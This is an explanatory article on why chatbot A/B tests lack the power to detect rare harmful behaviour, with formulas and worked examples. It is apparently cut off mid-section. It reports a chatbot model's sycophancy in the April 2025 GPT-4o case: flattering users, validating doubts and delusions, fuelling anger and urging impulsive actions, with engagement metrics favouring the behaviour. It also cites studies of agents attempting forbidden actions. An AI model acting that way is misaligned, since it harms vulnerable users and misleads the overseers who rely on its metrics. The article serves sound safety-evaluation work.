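# Statistical power of A/B tests to detect rare behavioral shifts in chatbots

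## What a chatbot A/B test measures, and what one missed in 2025

An A/B test is a randomized experiment that a company runs on its users. To test a new version of a chatbot, the company gives it to a random share of users (the treatment arm) and keeps another random share on the old version (the control arm). It then compares the arms on a metric, which can be any number it can compute for both, such as the share of replies that earn a thumbs-up or the share of users who return the next day. Because the company assigns users at random, the arms should be similar in age, mood, language and reasons for using a chatbot, apart from small chance differences. If the metric differs by more than chance can explain, the new version is the likely cause.

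A/B testing works well for behavior that occurs in a large share of conversations, but much less well for rare and serious behavior, such as a chatbot encouraging a delusion or giving dangerous medical advice. A test's statistical power is the chance that it detects a change of a given size when that change is real.

Suppose the old version gives some kind of harmful advice in one conversation out of a thousand, and the new version gives it twice as often. Each such conversation is an event. The base rate (the share of conversations with an event under the old version) is 0.1%, and the rate ratio (the new rate divided by the old one) is 2. With 10,000 conversations in each arm, the company should expect about 10 events in the control arm and 20 in the treatment arm.

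If a fair coin assigned each of the 30 events to one arm or the other, the split would be at least as lopsided as 20 to 10 about one time in ten. The coin represents the null hypothesis, the assumption that the two versions behave alike and the gap is due to luck. Analysts reject that assumption and report a change only when luck would seldom produce a gap at least as large as the one they see. They usually set the limit at 5%, which is the false positive rate, the chance that the test reports a change when there is none. Because one in ten is above that limit, the company would report no change, even though the new version in the example really does give harmful advice twice as often.

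Repeating the test would give different counts, perhaps 8 against 24 or 13 against 17. Over many repeats, a test of this size would detect the doubling about 40% of the time. This is its power against a doubling, and it is well below the 80% that planners usually want. The minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest change a test can detect with the planned power, is a rate ratio of nearly 3 here. The company could therefore find no significant difference and release a model that doubles the harm.

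All of this assumes that someone counts the events. Thumbs ratings and return visits can be counted directly from the logs, but to count harmful advice, someone has to define it, and then a person or a judge (a language model or classifier that labels conversations) has to go through the transcripts. Without that count, the test has no power to detect a change in harmful advice, however many users it includes.

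### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a chatbot A/B test involved sycophancy in GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes AI sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, often through flattery or agreement. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account of what went wrong.

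OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem dated May 2, gives a fuller account. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each, it often tested many small changes to the training process separately and then combined them in a single model. The April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which pushed the model toward the kinds of replies users had liked. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

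Before launch, OpenAI scored the candidate on fixed sets of test prompts, ran safety evaluations that mostly concerned malicious users, and had in-house experts talk to it at length. It also ran an A/B test with what OpenAI describes only as "a small number of our users". The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, users' preferences between two replies shown side by side, and usage patterns.

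The new model's scores on the test prompts looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, some were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. OpenAI weighed these subjective impressions against the favorable numbers and decided to launch the model.

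The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and reached all users on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late Sunday night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce this behavior. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

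*OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, published by The Decoder, summarizes a later New York Times investigation that added detail about the A/B test. The winning version, labeled HH internally, was favored because users came back more often. Daily and weekly return rates had by then become the key measures of ChatGPT's success. The Times also describes a stronger internal warning than OpenAI did. In its account, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for the chatbot's tone, found HH too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but management went ahead to prioritize engagement.

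That is hard to reconcile with a post-mortem in which testers had only a vague sense of unease, and the published record isn't enough to tell who is right. The accounts agree on the part that matters for statistics, which is that the metrics favored release while the people who had talked to the model had doubts. The software developer Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was giving more weight to the evaluations and A/B tests than to those people's doubts.

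### A missing metric or too few users

A test can miss a change like this if nobody counts sycophantic replies, because the difference then appears only in the transcripts and not in any metric. It can also miss the change if someone does count them but the test has too few users to distinguish the difference from chance. Adding users would solve only the second problem.

OpenAI's account supports the explanation that the tests lacked a metric for sycophancy. The company had no pre-deployment evaluation that tracked it, and conceded that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show the model's sycophancy in enough detail.

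The metrics the test did have may well have favored the worse model. Some evidence for this comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. These users chose to leave feedback, and they were using a different product, so the finding transfers to ChatGPT only loosely. If it does transfer, the more sycophantic arm looked better because of its sycophancy, and a bigger test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. The new reward signal makes this problem worse because it came from the same kind of click that the test used as a metric.

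A short test can also miss effects that appear later. In its first account, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. Someone may enjoy flattery in the first week but tire of it, or be harmed by it, in the third month, after a short test has ended.

A comparison between arms also can't detect behavior that both versions share. According to The Decoder, the March version that OpenAI restored had sycophancy problems too. If the control arm was already flattering users, even a comparison on a proper sycophancy metric would have shown only the increase.

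By August 2025, three months after the incident, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy in A/B tests, which the April test had not done. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results from early tests comparing gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, with the most recent GPT-4o. In a random sample of replies, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent with gpt-5-main for free users and 75% less prevalent for paid users (rate ratios of 0.31 and 0.25). OpenAI called the measurement preliminary and did not publish the underlying rates or the sample size.

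That does not entirely rule out the sample-size explanation, because OpenAI did not report in either of its accounts of the incident how many users or conversations the April test included, or how long it ran. "A small number" could be large in absolute terms. For example, one user in a thousand would have been 500,000 people a week. Without the figure, nobody outside the company can calculate the test's power to detect any behavior, or say what it would have found if OpenAI had been counting sycophantic replies. The speed with which the problem surfaced after launch doesn't settle the question either, because the launch both multiplied the number of users and brought in complaints and public reactions, which had not been among the test's metrics.

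### Common flattery and rare validation of delusions

The size of the test would have mattered more for some behaviors than for others, and "sycophancy" covers a wide range of them. Sharma and colleagues graded what they call reality distortion potential on a scale from none to severe. At the mild level, the chatbot is sycophantic or lets a small factual error pass. At the severe level, it confirms delusional beliefs, such as a government plot against the user, or supplies fabricated information.

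Mild sycophancy is common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophantic behavior in 9% of conversations where people asked what to do in their own lives, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Such conversations made up roughly 6% of the total, so sycophantic guidance appeared in about 0.5% of all conversations, not counting flattery about code or poems. At that rate, a test with 10,000 conversations in each arm would contain about 50 events in the control arm, and a doubling to 100 in the treatment arm would be very hard to attribute to chance. This calculation is illustrative and borrows a rate from a different chatbot a year later, but it suggests that a modest A/B test could have caught a doubling of ordinary flattery if someone had been labeling it, which strengthens the case for the missing metric.

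Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. At that rate, the same illustrative test would have fewer than 8 events in its control arm. The rate for validated delusions alone would be lower still, because the severe grade also includes fabricated information. Some of the worst patterns, such as endorsing a user's belief in organized stalking, ran over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. A judge given single replies picked at random could easily miss a "you're absolutely right" whose meaning depends on the earlier exchanges.

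Rates from staged conversations cannot stand in for the base rate in an A/B test. Some audits send a chatbot delusion-themed messages. One of them, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), found that ChatGPT-5 averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn and that GPT-4o did worse. Those figures describe how a model behaves once a conversation has turned to delusional themes, but the base rate in an A/B test also depends on how rarely real conversations turn to them.

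For that there are estimates from ChatGPT itself. In October 2025 OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave figures for three kinds of situation:

| Signs in the conversation | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

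The two columns differ because one person sends many messages in a week, so a base rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts users, conversations or messages. In the suicide row, the definitions also differ. The user figure covers explicit signs of potential planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one row. OpenAI called the numbers initial estimates and warned that small differences in measurement can change the result significantly because these conversations are so uncommon.

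More important for an A/B test, these rates measure how often users are in such situations, not how often the chatbot replies badly. A person who tells ChatGPT that aircraft are following them may get a careful answer, which a safety test would not count as a bad reply. Bad replies in these situations must be rarer than the situations themselves, but OpenAI did not publish how much rarer. It estimated that its latest update had cut undesired replies by 65% to 80%, but did not give the starting rate. It did publish scores on test conversations chosen to be difficult. In those about mental health, the new GPT-5 model met the company's standards 92% of the time and its predecessor 27%, but OpenAI cautioned that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

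Direct counts of bad replies in real traffic exist for other behaviors. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 for one of them. For replies to users with signs of psychosis or mania, the rate has to be assumed. If one in ten of those replies were bad, the base rate would be one in 100,000 messages. In a test with 10,000 messages in each arm, the expected number of bad replies would then be 0.1 in the control arm and, if the new version doubled the rate, 0.2 in the treatment arm. About three in four such tests would record no bad replies in either arm.

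## How many conversations a test needs

To plan an A/B test for a rare behavior, a company has to settle four numbers: the base rate, the smallest rate ratio it wants to detect, the false positive rate and the power. A short formula then gives the number of conversations for each arm. The simplest version assumes that conversations are independent and that the judge labels every one correctly. Neither assumption is quite true in practice, so a real test usually needs more conversations than the formula gives.

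### The formula for two proportions

Let p₁ be the true share of conversations with an event under the old version and p₂ the true share under the new one, with n conversations in each arm. By chance, the observed share in each arm will differ a little from the true share. The variance of the observed share measures this scatter and equals p(1 − p)/n, so it shrinks as the arm grows. The variance of the difference between the observed shares is the sum of the two variances. The square root of that sum is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the difference.

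A test with a two-sided false positive rate of 5% allows for a change in either direction and reports one when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would fall short of that threshold half the time, so the power would be 50%. To reach 80%, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors past the threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. The true difference must therefore be 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives:

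n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z_α/2 is 1.96, set by the false positive rate, and z_β is 0.84, set by the power. The square of their sum is 7.85. *Statistical primer*, a medical guide to such calculations, uses the average of the two rates in one term of its formula, but for rare events the two versions give almost the same answer.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. Detecting a fall in harmful replies from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per arm, the same number the formula gives. The largest of the eight benchmarks it examines had 2,100 prompts and 59% power.

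For rare events the formula becomes simpler, because 1 − p is almost 1 and drops out. With p for the base rate and r for the rate ratio, p₂ is r times p, and:

n ≈ 7.85 × (1 + r) / [(r − 1)² × p]

These are the conversations needed in each arm:

| Rate ratio | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in 10,000 | Base rate 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (doubling) | 23,500 | 235,000 | 2.35 million |
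| 1.5 | 78,500 | 785,000 | 7.85 million |
| 1.2 | 432,000 | 4.3 million | 43 million |
| 1.1 | 1.65 million | 16.5 million | 165 million |

Across a row, the required sample grows in inverse proportion to the base rate. The Win-Vector Blog's *Sample size and power for rare events* (2013) gives the same rule for web marketing, where a 1 in 1,000 event needs ten times the sample of a 1 in 100 event if the relative change is the same. Down a column, the sample grows much faster as the increase gets smaller, because the formula divides by the square of the excess r − 1. A 10% increase has a tenth of the excess of a doubling, but detecting it takes 70 times as many conversations.

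Web companies have the same problem when they test for changes in purchases and clicks. *The Low Base Rate Problem* (Miller, 2014) calculates that detecting a 10% relative increase in a behavior takes about 1,600 people per arm when half of them already show it, and about 1.6 million when one in a thousand does. The second figure is a little below the one in the table because Miller's calculator handles variance slightly differently.

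A company has to choose which rate ratio to put into the formula. In marketing, past experiments are a guide. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, draw on thousands of A/B tests and put typical effects below 1%, and rarely above 2% or 3%. For harmful behavior, it is more sensible to start with the smallest increase that would make the company hold back the release. If that is a 20% increase in something that happens once in 10,000 conversations, the test needs more than 8 million conversations across both arms. A popular chatbot has that much traffic, but the judge also has to label every conversation in the test.

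### Why the number of events matters

If the treatment doubles a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a test with 235,000 conversations per arm should produce about 24 events in the control arm and 47 in the treatment arm. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a test should produce the same counts with 2.35 million conversations per arm. Both tests need about 70 events in total, and the base rate only determines how many conversations it takes to collect them.

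This follows from the earlier coin comparison for 10 events against 20. If the arms are the same size and there is no real change, the number of events in the treatment arm, out of a known total, follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in that many tosses of a fair coin. A test can use this distribution directly, as in *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (2017), by adding up the probabilities of every split at least as lopsided as the observed one. This sum is the p-value, and the conversations without events hardly affect it.

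If the rate has doubled, two-thirds of the events should fall in the treatment arm. Detecting this is like distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands heads two times in three. In 70 tosses, a fair coin gives at least 44 heads or at least 44 tails about 4% of the time, so a split of 44 to 26 is enough to report a change. The biased coin averages 47 heads and reaches 44 nearly 80% of the time, which is about the planned power. A smaller change is like a less biased coin, so detecting it takes more events: about 200 for a rate ratio of 1.5, 950 for 1.2 and 3,500 for 1.1.

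Microsoft compares failure rates in its Azure cloud service on the same principle. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (Pandey, Dang and colleagues, 2020) describes a test for whether virtual machines with a new feature are interrupted more often than those without it. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that an interruption falls in a group equals that group's share of the total running time. If the treatment group has 10% of the running time, each interruption has a 10% chance of falling there.

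Some medical trials run until they have recorded a set number of events. According to *Innovating Clinical Trials for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, the main advantage is that planners no longer need an accurate guess of how common the event is, and the main drawback is that nobody knows in advance how long the trial will last. The approach would suit chatbot tests, where the base rate is often the least certain number in the plan. A company could stop the test when the judge has found 70 events across both arms combined. Stopping when the gap between the arms looks large, by contrast, raises the false positive rate unless the test allows for continuous checking.

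Event counts also show how many extra bad conversations a test exposes users to. In a test with equal arms planned to detect a doubling, about 24 of the 47 events in the treatment arm would not have happened under the old version, whatever the base rate. For a 10% increase, the number of extra bad conversations is about 165, because the test has to run much longer.

### A test with 100,000 users per arm

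OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a company tests a new chatbot version on 100,000 users for a week and keeps another 100,000 on the old one. Each group should contain about 70 users with such signs. Suppose also that the old version gives a bad reply to 10% of them and the new version to 20%.

The company would expect 7 users in the control arm and 14 in the treatment arm to get a bad reply. If it observed exactly those counts, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.09, which is the probability of getting 14 or more heads in 21 tosses of a fair coin. The two-sided p-value would be twice that, so the company would report no significant difference.

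An exact two-sided test of this size has only about a one in four chance of detecting the doubling from the base rate of 7 in 100,000 users, so it would probably miss it. For 80% power, the formula gives about 336,000 users in each arm.

Ignoring the 99,930 users per arm who are not in crisis would add little power, because the comparison would still rest on the same 7 and 14 events. It would save a great deal of labeling, though, if the company could reliably identify the users who are in crisis.

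### Exact tests for small counts

The sample size formula relies on the bell curve, which describes counts well when they are large. The approximation is worse with only a handful of events, because counts can't go below zero, have a lopsided distribution and move in whole steps. A test based on the bell curve can then have a false positive rate above the intended 5%. An exact test avoids this by using the binomial probabilities directly. The best known, Fisher's exact test, treats the total number of events as fixed. For rare events in equal arms, it's nearly the same as the coin calculation.

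Exact tests lose some power because of this guarantee. With 21 events, a split of 15 to 6 or more uneven, in either direction, occurs by chance 7.8% of the time, and a split of 16 to 5 or more uneven occurs 2.7% of the time. A test whose false positive rate must not exceed 5% therefore requires a split of at least 16 to 5. Its actual false positive rate is 2.7%, so it misses more real changes than a test at exactly 5% would.

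Statisticians have found ways to recover part of that loss. In *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*, Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025) use a computer to choose which outcomes count as significant, to maximize average power while keeping the false positive rate within its limit. They report power gains of up to 35% over Fisher's test. The computation is practical for up to roughly 300 participants, enough for many clinical trials but few A/B tests.

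For larger samples, Baas and colleagues recommend the mid-p version of Fisher's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Its false positive rate can slightly exceed the set level. For 7 events against 14, it lowers the one-sided p-value from 0.09 to 0.07, so the conclusion stays the same.

The choice of method can matter more when the p-value is nearer the significance threshold. Kohavi and colleagues reexamined a published test of rounded buttons on a website, which had 919 visits and a p-value of 0.037. A standard correction for small counts raised the p-value to 0.049. A company that chooses its method after seeing the counts can sometimes pick one that gives the conclusion it wants, so the test plan should specify the method.

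### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

A test may find no significant difference because nothing changed or because it recorded too few events, and the p-value alone doesn't show which. A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of rate ratios that fit the data. For 7 events with the old version and 14 with the new, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.75 to 5.9, so the data fit a new rate anywhere from a quarter lower than the old one to nearly six times as high.

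Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with real models in *PresenceBench*. They gave four chatbots a short description of the user's current state, such as how much mental load the person could handle. In one arm, they also gave instructions for adapting the reply to that state. Human raters then checked whether the replies met a minimum safety standard. In one scenario, a user develops stroke symptoms, and a reply fails if it suggests waiting.

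The raters found 6 failures in 72 cases with the state description and instructions, and 1 in 72 with neither (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.116). The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.6 percentage points fewer failures with the description and instructions to 15.7 points more. With only 7 failures in total, the coin calculation requires a 7 to 0 split for significance, so even 6 to 1 was not significant. If the true rates were the observed ones, the sample size formula gives about 150 cases per arm, twice what the study had.

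Arroyo Gallego and colleagues were careful to call the result a "sparse observed imbalance". They did not claim that it showed either reduced safety or safety, and they acknowledged that they had not planned the study's power. A product team under pressure to launch might well have reported from the same table that the safety check found no significant difference.

A larger study of AI agents shows that even a few hundred trials per group can be too few to detect small differences. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether models attempt fewer forbidden actions, such as opening confidential patient records, when software blocks those actions. It compared about 252 trials per group for each of six models. No model showed a significant difference, and the largest observed difference was 4.5 percentage points.

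The minimum detectable effect, however, was 10 to 13 points. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore concluded that they had detected no deterrent at that sample size, but that a smaller one was still possible. In the same study, they easily detected the effect of adding safety instructions to the prompt, which raised the share of trials without a forbidden action by 15 to 42 points, depending on the model. Samples of this size work well for detecting large changes in common behavior. But at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, 252 trials would produce 0.025 events on average, and the test would have practically no power to detect a doubling of that rate.

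In *Phantom Gains* (2026), researchers tested whether a model that trains on its own outputs becomes less likely to refuse requests. The change in question was about 10 points, but their test could detect only changes of about 11 points or more with 80% power. They did not conclude whether safety had eroded, only that any change was smaller than about 11 points. Even that conclusion is slightly too strong if it rests only on the minimum detectable effect, because a test with 80% power misses a change of that size one time in five. The upper end of a confidence interval is a better basis for such a limit.

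Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. The rounded buttons test had reported 55% more clicks. Kohavi and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2% increase would have required about 516,000 users per arm. Their three repeats, with 1.9 to 2.8 million users each, found increases of 0.16% to 0.73%, none of them significant. In a small test, an effect reaches significance only if chance has enlarged it. In the example with 21 events, the true change is a doubling, but a significant result requires a split of at least 16 to 5, an apparent tripling. A company that sees such a result has good reason to stop the release, but the true increase is probably smaller than the measured one.

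### Ruling out an increase with a non-inferiority test

For a guardrail metric (a measure that the new version must not worsen, whatever else it improves), a non-inferiority test is more suitable than an ordinary test. The analyst starts by assuming that the new version is worse by a stated margin, and it passes only if the data contradict that assumption. Too little data therefore leads to a failed test, whereas in an ordinary test it leads to a reassuring "no significant difference".

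Suppose the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and the company wants to rule out a doubling. It sets the margin at one extra event per 10,000 conversations and accepts a 5% chance of passing a version that really is that much worse. If the two versions in fact behave alike, the sample size for an 80% chance of passing is:

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p / margin² ≈ 124,000 conversations per arm

That is about half of the 235,000 needed to detect a doubling, for two reasons. The threshold for a one-sided test at 5% is 1.645 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for the two-sided test. The calculation also assumes that the new version has the same event rate as the old one, so the treatment arm has fewer events and its count varies less. With about 12 events expected in each arm, the new version would pass if it had at most about four more events than the old one.

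At counts this low, the details of the method noticeably affect how many conversations a test needs. SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, the manual for a widely used statistics program, describes a version that calculates the scatter as if the rate had risen by the margin. That version requires about 140,000 conversations per arm in this example.

How the margin is defined matters even more. Baas and colleagues distinguish margins set as an absolute difference from those set as a ratio. The figure of 124,000 applies when the margin is fixed beforehand at one extra event per 10,000. If the company instead defines the margin as twice the rate observed in the control arm, the margin also varies by chance, and the test needs about 260,000 conversations per arm.

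A margin that allows the rate to double is also generous. A version that raised the rate by 50% would still pass the 124,000-conversation test about 30% of the time. To rule out a 20% increase, the company would need about 3.1 million conversations per arm. Before seeing any results, it should choose a margin it can defend, because afterwards it can nearly always find one that the new version passes.

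In *PresenceBench*, the state instructions cut the cost of running the models by 22% to 47% on single questions. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues declined to call the savings an efficiency gain because they could not show that answers stayed as correct within the study's margin.

### What zero events can show

When a behavior is very rare, a test may end without a single event, but that still sets an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit, the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, is very nearly 3/n. Doctors have long used this "rule of three" for complications that have not yet occurred, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for samples above 30.

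So if 10,000 conversations contain no event, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the old version's rate is 1 in 10,000, this result doesn't rule out a tripling. To lower this upper limit to 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 conversations without an event. Kaur calculated that at a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 conversations would contain no event 37% of the time.

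The limit is also not an estimate of the rate. *PresenceBench* found no safety failures in 90 cases with GPT-5.6 Terra and 2 in 90 with Gemini 3.6 Flash. The interval for GPT runs up to 4.0% and the interval for Gemini from 0.3% to 7.8%, so the data can't say which model fails less often. (The rule of three would give 3.3% for GPT. The published interval is two-sided and reaches a little higher.)

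*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes typical tests as having 2,000 runs of a base model and 2,000 of a fine-tuned version. If neither model fails, both failure rates are probably below 0.15%, but the test can't show which is higher, and one could still be many times the other.

A reported rate of 0% is even less informative without its sample size. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which includes an audit of AI developers' published results, points out that 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule might not mean zero events. If rates are rounded to whole percentages, 4 failures in 1,000 would also appear as 0%. Medical reviewers have learned to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the events, a question that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* puts first. A judge that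 misses most events can report zero at almost any true rate.

### The cost of a small treatment arm

Companies often give a new version to 1% or 10% of users at first, so that fewer people are exposed if something is wrong. The sample size formula still applies, with one change. If the control arm has k times as many conversations as the treatment arm, its variance is k times smaller. Zarathu's *2 sided equality*, an online calculator, uses this form. For rare events, the number needed in the treatment arm becomes:

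n ≈ 7.85 × (1/k + r) / [(r − 1)² × p]

For a doubling at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the requirements are:

| Share of conversations in the treatment arm | Treatment arm | Control arm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 235,000 | 235,000 | 471,000 |
| 10% | 166,000 | 1.49 million | 1.66 million |
| 1% | 158,000 | 15.6 million | 15.8 million |

A larger control arm makes the estimate of the old rate more precise, but it doesn't reduce the sampling error in the new rate. The treatment arm needs at least 157,000 conversations, however large the control arm is. A 1% rollout therefore exposes only a third fewer conversations than an even split, and with the same traffic it takes more than 30 times as long. The company can save on labeling by having the judge review only part of the control arm, but this doesn't shorten the test.

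Companies are more likely to fix the length of the test and accept whatever power results. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations during the test, again with a base rate of 1 in 10,000. With an even split, a doubled rate would produce about 100 events in the treatment arm against 50 in the control arm, and the test would almost certainly detect it. With only 1% of conversations in the treatment arm, the company should expect one event there if nothing has changed and two if the rate has doubled. It would need at least four events to report an increase, and a doubled rate produces that many only about one time in seven.

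## When the same users supply many conversations

The sample sizes above count every conversation as independent evidence, which would be right if a million conversations came from a million people. But a company assigns versions to users, and one user's conversations share topics, moods and whatever the chatbot remembers about that person. Someone who thinks the neighbors are spying on them will probably bring it up more than once. If the new version confirms the belief on Monday, it may well do so again on Thursday, and the second event is weaker evidence about the new version than an event with a different user would be.

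Public chatbot logs contain many repeat users. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, has 1,009,245 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, or about five per address. *RAW* (2026) uses similar logs to study refusals. In its largest group, 92.9% of the 36,410 conversations came from an address that appeared more than once.

### The design effect

The intracluster correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how much one user's conversations resemble each other. It is 0 if they are no more alike than conversations by strangers, and 1 if they all have the same outcome. If every user has m conversations, the needed sample grows by this factor:

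design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Researchers in other fields use the same formula for students in one seminar group or patients in one clinic. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most correlations found in practice are between 0 and 0.20. For example, with 20 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.05, the formula gives 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. A million conversations from 50,000 users then provide as much information as about 513,000 independent ones. Detecting a doubling from 1 in 10,000 takes about 460,000 conversations per arm, compared with 235,000 if they were independent.

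A correlation of 0.05 is strong for a rare behavior. Once a user has had one event, the chance of an event in any of their other conversations is roughly the base rate plus ρ, which here is about 5%, or 500 times the base rate. The other 19 conversations will therefore contain 0.95 events on average. Including the first event, the total is 1.95, which equals the design effect. The test that needed 70 events now needs about 137.

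OpenAI's figures for signs of psychosis or mania (0.07% of weekly users, 0.01% of messages) allow a rough guess at ρ. If these users write as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows such signs, which implies a correlation of at least 0.14 between messages from the same user. If they write twice as many, the correlation could be half that. If each message showing signs had an independent one in ten chance of getting a bad reply, bad replies would be less correlated than the signs, with a ρ of about 0.014. If the chatbot instead fails repeatedly with the same few people, ρ could be far higher.

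### Heavy users

Users differ greatly in how much they chat, and this makes the problem worse. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a version of the formula for unequal numbers:

design effect = 1 + [(CV² + 1) × m̄ − 1]ρ

Here m̄ is the average number of conversations per user, and CV is the standard deviation of that number divided by m̄. The product (CV² + 1) × m̄ is the expected number of conversations had by the user in a randomly chosen conversation. Heavy users raise it because a random conversation is more likely to be one of theirs.

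In this illustration, the average stays at 20 conversations per user and ρ at 0.05:

| Conversations per user | Share from the heaviest 1% | Design effect | Needed per arm to detect a doubling from 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users have 20 | 1% | 1.95 | 460,000 |
| 99% have 18, 1% have 218 | 11% | 2.9 | 690,000 |
| 99% have 15, 1% have 515 | 26% | 8.1 | 1.9 million |

Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, measured this concentration at Facebook. In their search data, the average user was paired with fewer than five different results, but the average record came from a user with 35.5 records. Chat can be even more uneven. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a day on the Chai platform when half of 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The longest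 0.1% therefore probably contained more messages than the shorter half combined.

The Chai researchers found the average conversation length so unstable that they counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. A safety test that did the same would discard some of the long exchanges in which the worst behavior develops. Removing automated traffic is easier to justify. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traced huge spikes in a later release of WildChat to prompts with identical templates, apparently from people using the free service for bulk jobs such as translation. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that WildChat has more power users than a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs, so other products may not have the same concentration of conversations among a few users.

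Even the formula for unequal numbers can be too optimistic, because it assumes that heavy users are no more prone to events than light users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that emotionally charged conversations were largely concentrated in a small group of heavy users. If harmful replies follow the same pattern, a few people will account for a large share of the events.

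### Messages, conversations or users

A company can report the share of replies that are bad, the share of conversations with a bad reply or the share of users who get one. These rates can differ widely for the same number of bad replies. Suppose 100,000 users each have 10 conversations with 10 replies, and 1,000 of the 10 million replies are bad. In one case, 1,000 users get one bad reply each. In the other, 20 users get 50 each, filling five whole conversations:

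| Unit | 1,000 users, one bad reply each | 20 users, 50 bad replies each |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Conversations | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Users | 1% | 0.02% |

The reply rate is the same whether 1,000 bad replies are scattered across many users or all go to 20 people whose delusions the model repeatedly validates. The user rate differs between these cases, but it wouldn't change if the bad replies to those 20 people doubled. For severe harm it makes sense to report both rates, and to decide before the test which one will determine the release. The test also has much less power in the concentrated case, because all 1,000 events come from 20 people.

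Rates per reply or per conversation can also mislead because the new version can change the denominator. If each person gets twice as many replies and 50% more bad ones, the rate per reply falls by a quarter even though everyone sees more bad replies. Dividing by the number of users assigned to each arm avoids this, because that number doesn't depend on how the version behaves.

*MATRI* (2026), a test of a maternal health chatbot, kept that denominator intact. It randomly assigned 14,961 users to one design and 15,038 to another, and followed each for 14 days. Users who sent no substantive message stayed in the analysis with zero engagement. The fixed window also matters for a user rate, because the share of users with at least one event grows as the window lengthens.

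### Calculating the standard error

The simplest correct analysis is to assign each user one number, such as whether they had an event, and compare users between the two arms. To compare rates per conversation, the company needs a method that accounts for the grouping of conversations by user.

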